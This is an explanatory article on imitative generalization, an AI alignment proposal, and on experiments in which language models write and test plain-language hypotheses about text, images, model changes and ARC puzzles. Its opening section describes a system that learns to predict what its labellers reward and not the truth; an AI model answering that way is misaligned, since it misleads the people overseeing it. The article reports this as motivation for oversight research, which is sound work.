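# Language models that propose and test hypotheses in plain language, as evidence about imitative generalization

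## What imitative generalization requires and which parts have been tried

Imitative generalization is a proposal from AI alignment research for controlling how a machine learning system generalizes to cases unlike its training data. Developers search for a text that people find plausible and that helps people predict known answers. People, or models that imitate them, then use the text to answer new questions. Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2020 as "learning the prior". Beth Barnes (2021), who had worked on it with Christiano at OpenAI, described a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* and warned that it was closer to a research proposal than to an algorithm. Nobody has since built the whole scheme at scale. The evidence about it comes from experiments on its parts, in which language models write hypotheses in plain language and other models, programs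 or people score them.

### The gap between old data and new

Suppose a developer has a large set of questions with known answers, D, and wants to answer a second set, D′, whose answers are unknown. D might contain several years of past forecasts and their outcomes, and D′ might contain questions about the coming years. The usual method is to train a neural network on D and run it on D′.

Many rules fit D equally well but disagree about D′. The rule the network learns depends on its architecture and on the details of training, such as which rules gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of the network's weights) reaches most easily. These tendencies amount to a prior, a ranking of possible rules set before any data arrives. Nobody chose that ranking, and there is little reason to expect it to match what a sensible person would believe after studying D.

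One familiar result is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in D but is not what the label is about. Barnes described a more worrying result in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021). A system could score well on D by modelling the process that produces its scores and giving the answers that process rewards, rather than its best account of the world. Training can favour such a system. If two labels in every hundred are wrong, a system that answers truthfully loses marks on those two, while a system that predicts whatever the labellers wrote is marked correct. The two systems' answers may diverge on D′, and nobody will notice if the questions are too hard for people to answer.

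If D is small, someone can study all of it and then answer the questions in D′. This still works if D′ is very large, because people can answer a random sample of the questions and a model can learn to imitate their answers. The hard case is a D with millions or billions of examples, which no person can read. Imitative generalization tries to approximate what people would have concluded if they had read all of it.

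### The objective

Christiano proposes compressing D into a hypothesis, z, which is a human-readable text that describes how questions relate to answers. It can be anything from a sentence to a very long document. For the forecasting problem, z could contain a few methods for extrapolating trends, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities.

People make two kinds of judgment about z. The human prior is how plausible they find it before seeing the data. The human likelihood is how probable they find an answer y to a question x if they assume that z is true. The search is for the z that maximises

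log prior(z) + Σ log likelihood(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every labelled pair (x, y) in D. The winning hypothesis is written z\*.

This is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior multiplied by the likelihood of each observation, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. The formula treats the cases in D as independent once z is fixed, so z must include any information that one case gives about another. Because of this independence, nobody needs to look at D as a whole, and a labeller can use z to judge the answer to one question at a time.

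The likelihood term also distinguishes imitative generalization from asking a model to explain itself. A model could predict well and give a plausible explanation unrelated to how it made the prediction. In imitative generalization, z gets a high score only if people who rely on it predict well.

Barnes told AXRP that z can itself express uncertainty, so choosing a single best z is not intended to commit to one theory of the world. For example, a text about an epidemic might state that each infected person infects between two and three others, with every value in that range equally likely. The first term then becomes a penalty for how far z departs from people's prior beliefs (minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another). If the second term is averaged over the possibilities that z allows, the best z expresses exactly the beliefs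 that a Bayesian would hold after updating on all of D.

### Four steps

Searching over hypotheses would take far more judgments than people could supply, so Barnes has models make those judgments instead.

1. People answer samples of two questions: "how plausible is z?" and, for pairs from D, "how plausible is y as an answer to x, assuming z?" Developers train a model to imitate each kind of judgment. Since few people can report a log probability, labellers compare two hypotheses, or two cases, and the developers fit the scores to those comparisons.
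2. Using the two imitators, the developers search for the z with the highest total.
3. While the search runs, they go on collecting human judgments about the hypotheses it has reached, and retrain the imitators on them.
4. They hand z\* to people, who answer a sample of questions from D′ on the assumption that z\* is true. A third model learns to imitate those answers and then handles the rest of D′.

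The third step runs alongside the second, and the scheme would probably fail without it. A search strong enough to find good hypotheses will also find texts that an out-of-date imitator scores too highly. Fresh judgments keep the imitators' training data similar to the texts they have to score.

With that in place, every model works only on inputs like those it was trained on. One model imitates the prior, and it scores hypotheses similar to ones people have just scored. Another imitates the likelihood, and it is used only on questions from D with the current z. The final model trains on a random sample of D′ and answers other questions from D′. Neural networks are most reliable on such independent and identically distributed (IID) data. People generalize from D to D′ themselves, using z\*.

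Random sampling gives assurance only about average behaviour, so a model that gave a disastrous answer to one question in ten million would very likely pass. The protection also depends on models being good enough to imitate human judgment. Barnes notes that with weaker imitators, a mixture of human and model abilities determines how the system generalizes.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes's main example is a set of dog photographs labelled by breed. The labellers know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. Every husky in D happens to stand on snow, while some huskies in D′ stand on grass. One candidate z describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another identifies a husky by the many white pixels in the lower half of the picture.

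An example with invented numbers shows how the objective favours one hypothesis over another. Suppose D has 20 husky photographs, and a labeller using either hypothesis gives "husky" a probability of 0.9 for each. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is about -0.105, so both hypotheses score about -2.1 on the data, and the photographs don't favour either one. Now suppose the labellers' prior log scores are -5 for the wolf-like dog and -15 for the white pixels, because people expect a breed to depend on the animal rather than the ground beneath it. The totals are then -7.1 and -17.1. The gap of 10 means odds of e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of the dog. A labeller given that description will probably label a husky on grass correctly, and the final model learns from that label.

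The prior's contribution is fixed, while the data term grows with every example. Suppose the pixel rule fitted slightly better, with a probability of 0.95 per photograph against 0.9 for the dog description. It would gain about 0.054 with each photograph, draw level after 185, and win from then on. A human prior can decide between hypotheses that fit equally or almost equally well, but a large dataset in which the shortcut has even a small real advantage will outweigh the prior, unless people find the shortcut almost impossible to believe.

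Barnes raised an extreme case of this on AXRP. One hypothesis that does very well on D is an instruction to copy the output of a big neural network, but this brings back the original problem, since nobody knows what the network will do on D′. People therefore have to give the instruction a very low prior. They also need a readable alternative that fits D nearly as well, or the network's better fit will outweigh its low prior. Barnes hoped that whenever some structure could be extracted from the network and shown to people, a hypothesis containing that structure would score best. She thought this was "sort of doable" but was confused about how to represent hypotheses so that it would happen.

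Others doubt that people have good priors to offer, because humans are bad at judging the probability of even fairly simple statements, which is much of the reason for doing science. The usual answer is that science mostly supplies data, and scientists still need a prior to choose among the endless theories that fit the data, as when they prefer simple ones. If people with good assistance came to think that a network's built-in prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. This answers the objection in principle, but only experiments can show how accurate the judgments of actual labellers would be.

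The husky example is also an easy case for the scheme, because people already know how to recognise huskies, and labellers who didn't could look through D and make notes. Barnes acknowledges that the full procedure is worthwhile only when the link between features and labels is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

### What z would have to hold

In the cases that matter, then, z will be long. Barnes gives three reasons why that is awkward if z is plain text.

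People may not have time to read the whole hypothesis. They could get help from debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge and cite the relevant passages, or from amplification, in which a person works through a question with the help of many model calls. Searching is also harder in text than in a network, because words have no gradient, which training algorithms use to determine which way to adjust each weight. Barnes suggests having people propose and revise hypotheses and training a model to imitate how they explore. She thinks the largest difficulty is that some knowledge may not fit into words at any reasonable length. Writing down everything a vision model knows about images would take an enormous text, and it is hard to see what instructions would let a person predict how proteins fold.

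A long z also makes the prior harder to judge. If z is a thousand independent claims and people are 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. This is a penalty of about 10 in natural log terms, as large as the gap between the wolf-like dog and the white pixels. People would have to compare two long texts, or judge whether an edit makes a text more or less plausible, without holding all of it in mind.

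In the alternative version in Barnes's post, z is a neural network with written notes on its parts. For example, notes might label one circuit as a detector of pointed ears and another as a detector of fur. The developers would adjust weights and notes together, so that people found the combination plausible and could predict well with it. A false note, such as "ears" on a detector of boats, would lead people to wrong answers. The prior is still needed, because a snow detector labeled "husky" would predict D perfectly well. People would grow suspicious only if they saw that the circuit took no input from ears, tail or coat. This version is close to interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, and shares that field's open problems. Barnes told AXRP in 2021 that she knew of no version that seemed likely to work. She thought the hard part was finding a representation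 that is as easy to optimize as a big network and that a person can still understand.

### Parts built separately

Experimenters have mostly used short texts and tried one or two parts of imitative generalization at a time. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, had the language model GPT-3 suggest how two collections of text differ and a second model check the suggestions. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, fitted a prior over plain-language hypotheses to human judgments. Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, improved a model's behaviour by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. The table compares these experiments with what a full implementation would need. A proposer is the model that reads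 examples and writes candidate hypotheses, and a verifier is whatever checks how well a candidate fits.

| Part | What the full scheme needs | What these experiments supply |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | A search that reaches good hypotheses about all of D | Zhong and colleagues: GPT-3 reads ten samples at a time and writes candidates |
| Human likelihood | People's answers assuming z, or a faithful imitation of them | Zhong and colleagues: a verifier model stands in for crowdworkers |
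| Human prior | People's view of z before they see the data | Ellis: a prior fitted to human judgments, with no need for anyone to write a hypothesis |
| A long enough z | Room for whatever a network could learn from D | Biddulph and colleagues: written instructions, which in two of three tasks earned less reward than ordinary training of the weights |
| Use on D′ | People's answers to new kinds of question, assuming z\* | Missing from the scoring by Zhong and colleagues, which draws on the same two collections that the hypothesis describes |

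The second row is closer to the proposal than it may look. Zhong and colleagues define the meaning of a hypothesis by human judgment, so one text is "more positive" than another if most crowdworkers consider it so. Their verifier approximates those votes, much as Barnes's second imitator approximates the human likelihood. But they rank hypotheses by accuracy alone and use nothing in place of a prior, so the wolf-like dog and white pixels hypotheses would tie.

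In April 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors, summarised it in *Early 2022 Paper Round-up* (2022), and Christiano commented that its motivation and approach overlapped a good deal with imitative generalization. The work appealed to Christiano because even weak systems already show the central difficulty, which is that models learn things from large datasets that people do not know. Christiano did not expect plain-language hypotheses to capture most of what models can learn, but thought they might still narrow the gap between models and the people overseeing them. Christiano's long-run interest was in classifiers that generalize safely to data without labels. Christiano also had a reservation about the paper's claims, which was that a hypothesis that tells two collections apart need not capture most of the differences between them.

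Christiano also suggested that when a developer fine-tunes a classifier, the software could return a plain-language hypothesis and a figure for how much of the classifier's performance it explains. The figure would come from predicting the judgments people would make using only the hypothesis, then comparing the accuracy of those judgments with the classifier's. The comment gives no formula, but a natural one measures improvement over guessing. If a classifier is right 90% of the time on a two-way choice where guessing is right 50% of the time, and the predicted human judgments are right 80% of the time, the hypothesis explains 30 of the 40 percentage points gained, or 75%.

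A low figure would mean that the classifier relies on something the text leaves out. A high figure is reassuring only if the text is sensible. "Many white pixels in the lower half" might explain nearly all the performance of a bad husky classifier, and reading it would show the developer what to fix. Christiano expected the measure to catch many such bugs and spurious correlations, and thought the figure might come very close to 100% for systems mostly below human ability. Replacing the opaque classifier with predicted human judgments would be a small working case of imitative generalization. With a figure that high, it could be worth doing, especially where the training data is patchy, people have strong priors or mistakes on new data would do serious harm.

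Christiano wrote that, as far as he knew, his writing on the subject had played no part in the text-differences work. Direct tests of imitative generalization remained scarce. In June 2026, a reader of a paper by Biddulph and colleagues noted "big similarities to imitative generalization" in its method and said they knew of no empirical work on the idea.

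## Describing how two collections of text differ

Zhong and colleagues built their 2022 system to read two large collections of text and describe how they differ, a task that is slow for people. Several later tools for comparing datasets, or the outputs of two language models, use the same two stages, a proposer followed by a verifier. Together, these systems are an extended test of searching for hypotheses by how well they predict, with almost no prior.

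### A score with no prior

The system looks for a sentence that is truer of a target collection than of a reference collection. Each hypothesis is a string of words, s, such as "is military-related" or "is longer in sentence length". Take a text x₁ from the target and a text x₀ from the reference. Then

h_s(x₁, x₀) = 1 if people consider x₁ more s than x₀, and 0 otherwise,

where "people" means the majority of a group of crowdworkers. The score of s is its classification accuracy, the average of h_s over random pairs. A sentence unrelated to the difference scores about 0.5, and one that always picks out the target text scores 1.

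This score stands in for the human likelihood. The question x is a pair of texts in unknown order, the answer y is which of them came from the target, and a person answers by assuming that target texts are more s. The human likelihood uses the probability that the person gives to the right answer, while accuracy only counts right answers. In the simple case where a person is right on a share p of the pairs and has confidence p each time, the average log likelihood is p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). This rises with p above one half, so the most accurate sentence also has the highest likelihood.

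In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues write out a Bayesian version of their task, which has the same form as the objective of imitative generalization and includes a prior, p(s). They offer the formula as a guide for later research. Their own system treats p(s) as uniform, so the prior does not affect which candidate it chooses.

Restoring a human prior would mostly change the order of sentences with nearly equal accuracy. Over 400 pairs, and under the same assumption about confidence, a sentence with an accuracy of 0.80 is about 16 natural log units ahead of one with 0.77. People would have to find the more accurate sentence over five million times less plausible than the other for the prior to reverse their order.

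The proposer introduces a weak preference for plausible hypotheses. A hypothesis that GPT-3 never writes cannot be selected, and training on hand-picked hypotheses makes GPT-3 write the kind the researchers had in mind. But once GPT-3 has proposed a hypothesis, its plausibility no longer affects whether it is selected.

### Writing and checking candidates

GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens (word pieces) at a time, so the proposer's prompt contained five samples from each collection, followed by the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". GPT-3 tended to complete this with two claims, for example that group 1 is more positive while group 0 is ungrammatical. The verifier could not check such a sentence as a single statement, so the researchers blocked GPT-3 from generating the word "group" and cut off its text at the first comma or full stop.

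The collections also overlapped, so a random sample from the target might not show the difference at all. To address this, the researchers trained a separate classifier to tell the collections apart and filled some prompts with the texts it classified with the most confidence. They drew samples from the top 5%, the top 20% and the whole collection, made ten prompts at each level and took two completions from each prompt, which gave 60 candidates.

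The verifier was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It received one text from each collection and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" It answered twice, with the texts in both orders. If V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the corrected score for a pair is

½ [V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1].

A pair scores 1 if the model answers "yes" only when the target text is in position A, and 0 if it answers "yes" only when the reference text is there. If both answers are the same, the pair scores one half, so a general tendency to answer "yes" doesn't raise a candidate's score. The system averaged each candidate's score over 400 random pairs and returned the five candidates with the highest averages.

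No training data existed for either model's task, so the researchers made some. They wrote ten hypotheses and had GPT-3 suggest more until they had 302, ranging from "is written in first person" to "supports universal healthcare". GPT-3 then wrote texts to fit each one. The researchers barred the most obvious words, so that a text for "loves school" could not just repeat the phrase. Three crowdworkers voted on whether each text fit its hypothesis, and the researchers wrote more by hand for any hypothesis left with fewer than five texts. The counterexamples were mostly texts written for other hypotheses. From this data, the proposer learned to recover a hypothesis from five texts that fit it and five that don't, and the verifier learned to pick which of two texts fits a hypothesis better.

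The crowdworkers' votes correspond to the first step of Barnes's procedure, in which models learn to imitate human judgments. The later step of collecting fresh judgments is missing. All the votes came before the search, and nobody retrained the verifier on the hypotheses the search produced.

### Results on 54 tasks

The main test used 54 classification tasks, each with at least one human description of the positive class. The researchers graded 1,350 generated descriptions against the human ones, without knowing which version of the system had produced each. In the table, a task is a success if a description had mostly the same meaning as a human one or was close to it.

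| Version of the system | Best of five descriptions | Top-ranked description only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie (13 billion parameters), no fine-tuning, no verifier | 4 of 54 (7%) | 3 (6%) |
| The same, with the verifier | 17 (31%) | 11 (20%) |
| Fine-tuned Curie, with the verifier | 33 (61%) | 24 (44%) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion parameters), with the verifier | 41 (76%) | 32 (59%) |
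| The training hypotheses as the only candidates, with the verifier | 10 (19%) | 7 (13%) |

Checking the candidates raised the first figure from 7% to 31% with no change to the proposer. Fine-tuning added another 30 percentage points, and the last row shows that the proposer was not merely repeating its training data. The researchers did not measure how much the verifier still helps after fine-tuning, but they found that it removed some bad outputs, including sentences that rambled about a single sample.

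The 76% comes from lenient scoring, which counts the best of five descriptions for each task and allows loose matches, such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports". If only the top-ranked description counts and it must have mostly the same meaning as the correct one, the best version succeeded on 13 tasks, or 24%.

Some of the failures occurred because the human descriptions were flawed. Researchers had often used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective from objective writing. The system described its two classes as quotes from film reviews and film plot summaries, which is what its creators had collected. The graders had to mark descriptions like this as unrelated to the official ones. The system also found shortcuts in other datasets, such as the hyperlinks in a collection of spam messages.

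A smaller test compared the system with a person. The researchers sorted about 10,000 Wikipedia sentences into 64 clusters and chose ten at random. One researcher, acting as the expert, read 20 samples from each cluster and wrote a description, then picked the best of the system's five descriptions. Based on crowdworkers' judgments, the system's descriptions had an average accuracy of 0.80 and the expert's had 0.77. Zhong and colleagues say the system was at least level with the expert on most clusters. The test can't support a stronger claim because it covered only ten clusters and one expert, and the system benefited from having the expert choose its best description.

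### What a good separator leaves out

Christiano's reservation is that a sentence can separate two collections without capturing most of their differences. For example, if one collection consists of English articles about sport and the other of French articles about art, "is in English" scores a perfect 1 but omits the difference in subject matter.

Zhong and colleagues recognised the related limit that one short sentence may not fully describe a difference with many aspects. Users can therefore read further down the ranked list of hypotheses, and future systems might combine several hypotheses into one.

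They also pointed out that people don't all interpret a sentence the same way. For example, annotators from different social backgrounds disagree about what counts as "offensive", so the same hypothesis could score well with one group of crowdworkers and badly with another. In imitative generalization, the human likelihood therefore depends on which humans supply it. A majority vote gives each pair a definite answer but hides the disagreement.

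People who compare texts for a living also have no standard measure. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), users of language models spoke readily about the "diversity" or "similarity" of outputs but did not share a definition of either term. One wondered whether stories with different plots are similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

### Choosing which difference to look for

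One response is to let the user say what kind of difference matters. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a task called D5, in which the system receives a goal along with the two collections. For example, a doctor might supply patients' reports about two drugs and ask how the side effects compare.

A discovery in D5 has to be valid and relevant. Validity is the average certainty that the discovery is true of a text in the first collection, minus the same average for the second. Each certainty runs from 0 to 1 and comes from three crowdworkers. Relevance is a rating of 0, 1 or 2 against the user's goal. If the goal is to learn how the writing style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones, "achieves higher scores" is valid but irrelevant, because it doesn't describe style.

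The system encourages relevance by including the goal in the proposer's prompt, but it doesn't filter out irrelevant candidates. It does filter for validity, which is estimated by a validator, the language model Flan-T5 trained further on crowdworkers' judgments. The system drops any candidate for which a t-test gives a p-value above 0.001, meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance more than one time in a thousand.

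To test whether the goal helped, the researchers generated 300 pairs of collections that differed in two known ways. The difference the user had asked about was often only partial, while a second, irrelevant difference was always complete. For example, the user might have asked about topic when the two collections usually differed in topic but always differed in language. A system that maximised accuracy would report the difference in language. With both the goal and the validator, GPT-4 as proposer found the right difference in 27% of problems. This fell to 15% without the goal, 8% without the validator and 5% without either.

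Those scores are low and come from early-2023 models, but the comparison between them is still informative. The goal fills a small part of the role of a human prior, because it adds information that the data lacks about which hypotheses people want. However, it expresses what the user finds interesting, and a person could find "patients mention paranoia" highly relevant and also very unlikely to be true.

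The team also gathered 675 real problems containing 4.4 million texts in total. On a sample of 100 problems, the researchers rated 79% of the proposer's hypotheses fully relevant when it had the goal and 52% when it did not. On the whole set, the system reported 3,296 discoveries. Having people check them all was too expensive, so the researchers picked 21 that looked promising and had crowdworkers judge them on texts the system had not seen. They kept 13, using a procedure that limits the expected share of false findings to 10%. One of the 13 was that reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline.

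Significance tests guard against chance, but not against a validator that misreads the sentence. The validator's estimate of the legroom gap was 0.38, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵, while the crowdworkers' estimate was 0.16. With thousands of texts, even a modest systematic error by the validator will look highly significant.

A side experiment bears directly on the missing step in Barnes's procedure. The researchers trained a smaller proposer on whichever of its own hypotheses a model scored highest. The hypotheses' average validity rose from 0.22 to 0.37 in the model's scores and from 0.07 to 0.10 in crowdworkers' ratings. People did find the new hypotheses better, but most of the apparent gain was only in the model's scores. Optimizing against a fixed imitator of human judgment produced the kind of gap that fresh human judgments are supposed to close.

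### Sets of images

The same approach works on images if a model can connect them with words. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system called VisDiff. A vision model first captions 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes phrases describing how the sets differ. CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in the same numerical space, then measures how closely each image matches each phrase.

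VisDiff ranks phrases by AUROC, the chance that a random image from the target set matches the phrase better than a random image from the reference set. This is the 2022 accuracy score in another form, with CLIP's measure of similarity in place of crowdworkers' judgments. Unlike the 2022 verifier, which learned from human votes on whether a sentence applied, VisDiff's ranker was not trained on such votes for this task. It is therefore further from the human likelihood, although it was the most accurate of the rankers tested.

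The benchmark contains 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. The 50 hardest pairs contrast things like people doing yoga in the mountains with people meditating there. On these, VisDiff scored 61% with its first answer and 80% with the best of its first five, with half credit for partial matches. On the 50 easiest pairs, it scored 88% and 99%. Keeping the same proposer but replacing CLIP with a vision model's yes-or-no answers, which don't capture how well each image fits, cut the first-answer score on the hardest pairs to 38%.

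VisDiff's captions were often too generic to show how the two sets of images differed. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) used more detailed descriptions in the same pipeline and got better answers on five of six failures that the VisDiff paper had reported.

In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) rebuilt VisDiff with recent models that anyone can download. On 180 new pairs of web image sets showing things found on roads, their best version scored 73% with its first answer and 88% with its first five. On images from real driving datasets, the best first-answer scores were 60% and 64%. These pairs differ from VisDiff's, so the scores do not measure progress since 2023. However, captions no longer work better than giving the proposer the images directly, because newer models can process many images at once.

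Even with that ability, the model did better with the second stage. Truetsch and colleagues gave a model 100 images from each set and had it propose and rank the differences in one pass. It scored 64% on the web images, against 73% for the two-stage version, and the gap was wider on less tidy sets. When the researchers shuffled each pair of sets together completely, so that no statistical difference remained, the single-pass version still named the original difference 35% of the time. It had detected two kinds of picture and reported them as a difference between the sets.

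Every version failed on rare differences. Accuracy held up until about half the images in each set were irrelevant additions, then fell quickly. In one large driving dataset, only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances, but a developer would want to know if a new city had more of them. Even when a difference is common, a true and useful description of it can separate the images poorly. When the team compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, they could confirm all eight top hypotheses from other evidence, but "people wearing work vests" had an AUROC of only about 0.54, barely above chance.

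### Comparing two language models

By 2025 the most active use of the method was comparing models. Developers often release new versions, and a fixed set of tests detects only the changes that somebody thought to test for. When two versions answer the same prompts, their answers form two collections of text, and hypotheses about how the collections differ describe how the model may have changed.

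*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of whether such a hypothesis can recover a known change. The researchers gave a Gemini model from September 2025 a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. A proposer model read 20 pairs of answers to prompts on a single theme and wrote one hypothesis. A second model then scored how well each new answer fitted the hypothesis, without being told which version wrote it. The researchers kept hypotheses whose scores distinguished the two versions after a correction for the number of tests.

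The method recovered the persona in all 144 runs, meaning that at least one hypothesis from prompts about something else described the persona. It did far better than the 2022 system, although a model following a persona is also an easier target than many of the 54 tasks.

The results for individual hypotheses quantify Christiano's reservation. Nearly every theme produced a hypothesis that passed the test, but on average only 65% of the themes produced one that described the persona. The other hypotheses mostly named related, vaguer traits, yet they still separated the two versions with an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that described the persona. A hypothesis could therefore pass a strict test on new data without identifying what the researchers had changed.

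The score also rewards hypotheses for making more claims, because one that mentions tone, format and opinions gives the second model more clues than one that mentions tone alone. The highest-scoring hypotheses therefore tend to be long lists of loosely connected claims, and Pope and colleagues caution against reading every clause of a successful hypothesis as an accurate account of the cause. The 2022 system avoided such lists by cutting sentences at the first comma. A human prior would be a less crude solution, because each extra claim would have to improve the predictions enough to justify including it.

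The method found side effects of real changes that a standard test had missed. After the researchers edited ten facts in a Llama model, its answers to a set of yes-or-no personality questions hardly changed, but its longer answers kept drifting towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits concerned Tirana, Albania's capital. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 hypotheses drawn from the personality prompts passed, which is some evidence that the method does not invent differences. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) likewise applies statistical limits on false findings to automated audits of model behaviour.

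Another approach replaces the proposer with a ready-made list of hypotheses. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many separate features, most of which respond to a recognisable concept. About 61,500 of these features had short labels. To compare two collections, they counted how often each feature appeared in each collection and picked out the largest differences, so the search covered every labelled hypothesis at once. They found, for example, that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. On average, their method found larger differences than methods using language models alone, which cost two to eight times as much. *BehaviorBox* (2025) used the same kind of network to find types of text on which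 one model outperforms another.

The advantage looked smaller in a direct comparison. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language-model method and found that it and the autoencoder method were about equally good at predicting unseen answers. Their descriptions differed, however. The language model wrote that a new version of Gemini "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Both descriptions are true, but a person would find the first much easier to apply to a new case.

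Kempf and colleagues also split the usual score into two parts. Frequency is how often the behaviour appears in either model's answers, and accuracy is how often it points to the right model when it does appear. The split matters most for rare and serious behaviour. One of their test models had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this model gives harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. The 2022 scoring method, which counts the remaining prompts as coin tosses, would give it about 0.52. The model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model, so a hypothesis about length would rank far above the one about harmful advice.

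Their other test model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, and neither method found this assumption. The model's answers to their prompts never stated it explicitly, so no description of those answers could have included it. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for such changes in the probabilities each model assigns to possible next tokens, which can shift even when the answers look the same.

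## Inferring rules from a few examples and checking them with programs

A rule that turns an input into an output is a stricter test of how much a short text can convey than a sentence that tells two collections apart. The rule has to determine every detail of the output, while the sentence only has to be truer of one collection than of the other. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) searched for such rules in *Learning with Latent Language*, several years before GPT-3. They knew of no earlier work that treated learning in general as a search over sentences.

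Their system had two networks. The interpreter predicted an output from an input and a description, after training on other tasks that came with descriptions. The proposer read a new task's examples and wrote 10 or 100 candidate descriptions. The system kept the candidate that gave the interpreter the lowest loss on the examples, then applied it to new inputs. The loss is essentially the negative log probability of the right answers, so the search maximised the likelihood term of imitative generalization, with the interpreter in place of a person.

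One task showed five words that a hidden rule had altered and asked for the altered form of a sixth. Searching over sentences got 76% right, compared with 62% for the best alternative. On a task with pictures of coloured shapes, the scores were 70% and 64%, but the descriptions chosen by the search rarely matched the true ones, even when the predictions were correct. Andreas and colleagues also tried replacing sentences with regular expressions, a formal notation for text patterns, which a program executed exactly. Regular expressions scored 90% on the validation tasks, compared with 80% for sentences. Andreas and colleagues saw no reason to avoid an accurate execution engine where one exists.

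### Hypothesis Search

In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) kept the hypotheses in plain language and added programs to execute them exactly. They worked mainly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

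1. GPT-4 reads the example grids as arrays of digits, together with two other puzzles that people have described, and writes 64 hypotheses in plain language.
2. GPT-4 condenses the 64 into eight, or a person picks out a correct one if there is any.
3. For each remaining hypothesis, GPT-4 writes eight Python programs. Its prompt contains both the hypothesis and the example grids.
4. The computer runs the programs on the examples. If a program reproduces every output, the system applies it to the test grid. If none does, GPT-4 sees an example that a program got wrong, with the wrong output or the error message, and writes a corrected version. This can happen up to three times.
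5. If every program still fails somewhere, the system uses the one that reproduces the most examples.

The second step exists to save money. Eight programs and two rounds of revision cost up to $1.50 per hypothesis, so testing all 64 could have cost almost $100 per puzzle.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 100 puzzles from ARC's public training set. The table gives the percentage of test grids that each version got exactly right.

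| Source of the hypothesis | Before revision | After up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None: GPT-4 predicts the grid directly | 17 | – |
| None: GPT-4 writes 64 programs | 23 | – |
| GPT-4, condensed from 64 to 8 | 24 | 30 |
| GPT-4, correct one selected by a person | 26 | 33 |
| Written by a person | 38 | 45 |

In the paper's main comparison, condensed hypotheses scored 30% and programs alone scored 23%, but this gap probably overstates what the hypotheses contributed. Wang and colleagues do not describe revising the programs written without hypotheses, and before revision the condensed hypotheses scored only 24%. That one-point difference is too small to be meaningful on 100 puzzles.

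Two easier problem sets provide better evidence that writing hypotheses in plain language helps. On a one-dimensional version of ARC, writing hypotheses before programs raised accuracy from 61% to 73%, with fewer programs. On rules for transforming lists of numbers, it raised accuracy from 59% to 69% with the same number of programs. On a set of text-editing problems, programs alone solved 94%, and adding hypotheses did not improve on that.

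The ARC figures reported for this work come from two runs. The conference abstract by Wang and colleagues reports the earlier one, on 40 puzzles, in which direct prediction scored 12.5%, condensed hypotheses 27.5% and selected hypotheses 37.5%. Hypotheses written by people also scored 37.5% in that run, so GPT-4's best hypotheses looked as useful as human ones. In the larger run, the human hypotheses scored 12 points higher than GPT-4's best.

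### Where the failures occurred

GPT-4 proposed 64 hypotheses for each of the 100 puzzles, and a person reading them found a correct one for only 49 puzzles. GPT-4 turned 33 of those 49 correct hypotheses into correct programs. So 51 of the 67 failures seem at first to come from the lack of a correct hypothesis, and the other 16 from the programming.

Even when people wrote a rule for every puzzle, the system solved only 45. Replacing the proposer with people therefore gained 12 puzzles, far fewer than 51, probably because rules that are hard to find also tend to be hard to program. One such rule required the solver to find an irregular shape and fill it in an irregular pattern, and GPT-4 failed even when it had a correct hypothesis.

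Condensing the candidates removed some correct hypotheses and made others vague. Of the 30 puzzles solved this way, 28 had a correct hypothesis among the original 64, compared with the 33 that GPT-4 solved when a person chose the hypotheses. In the other two, GPT-4 found a working program although a person had judged all 64 original hypotheses wrong.

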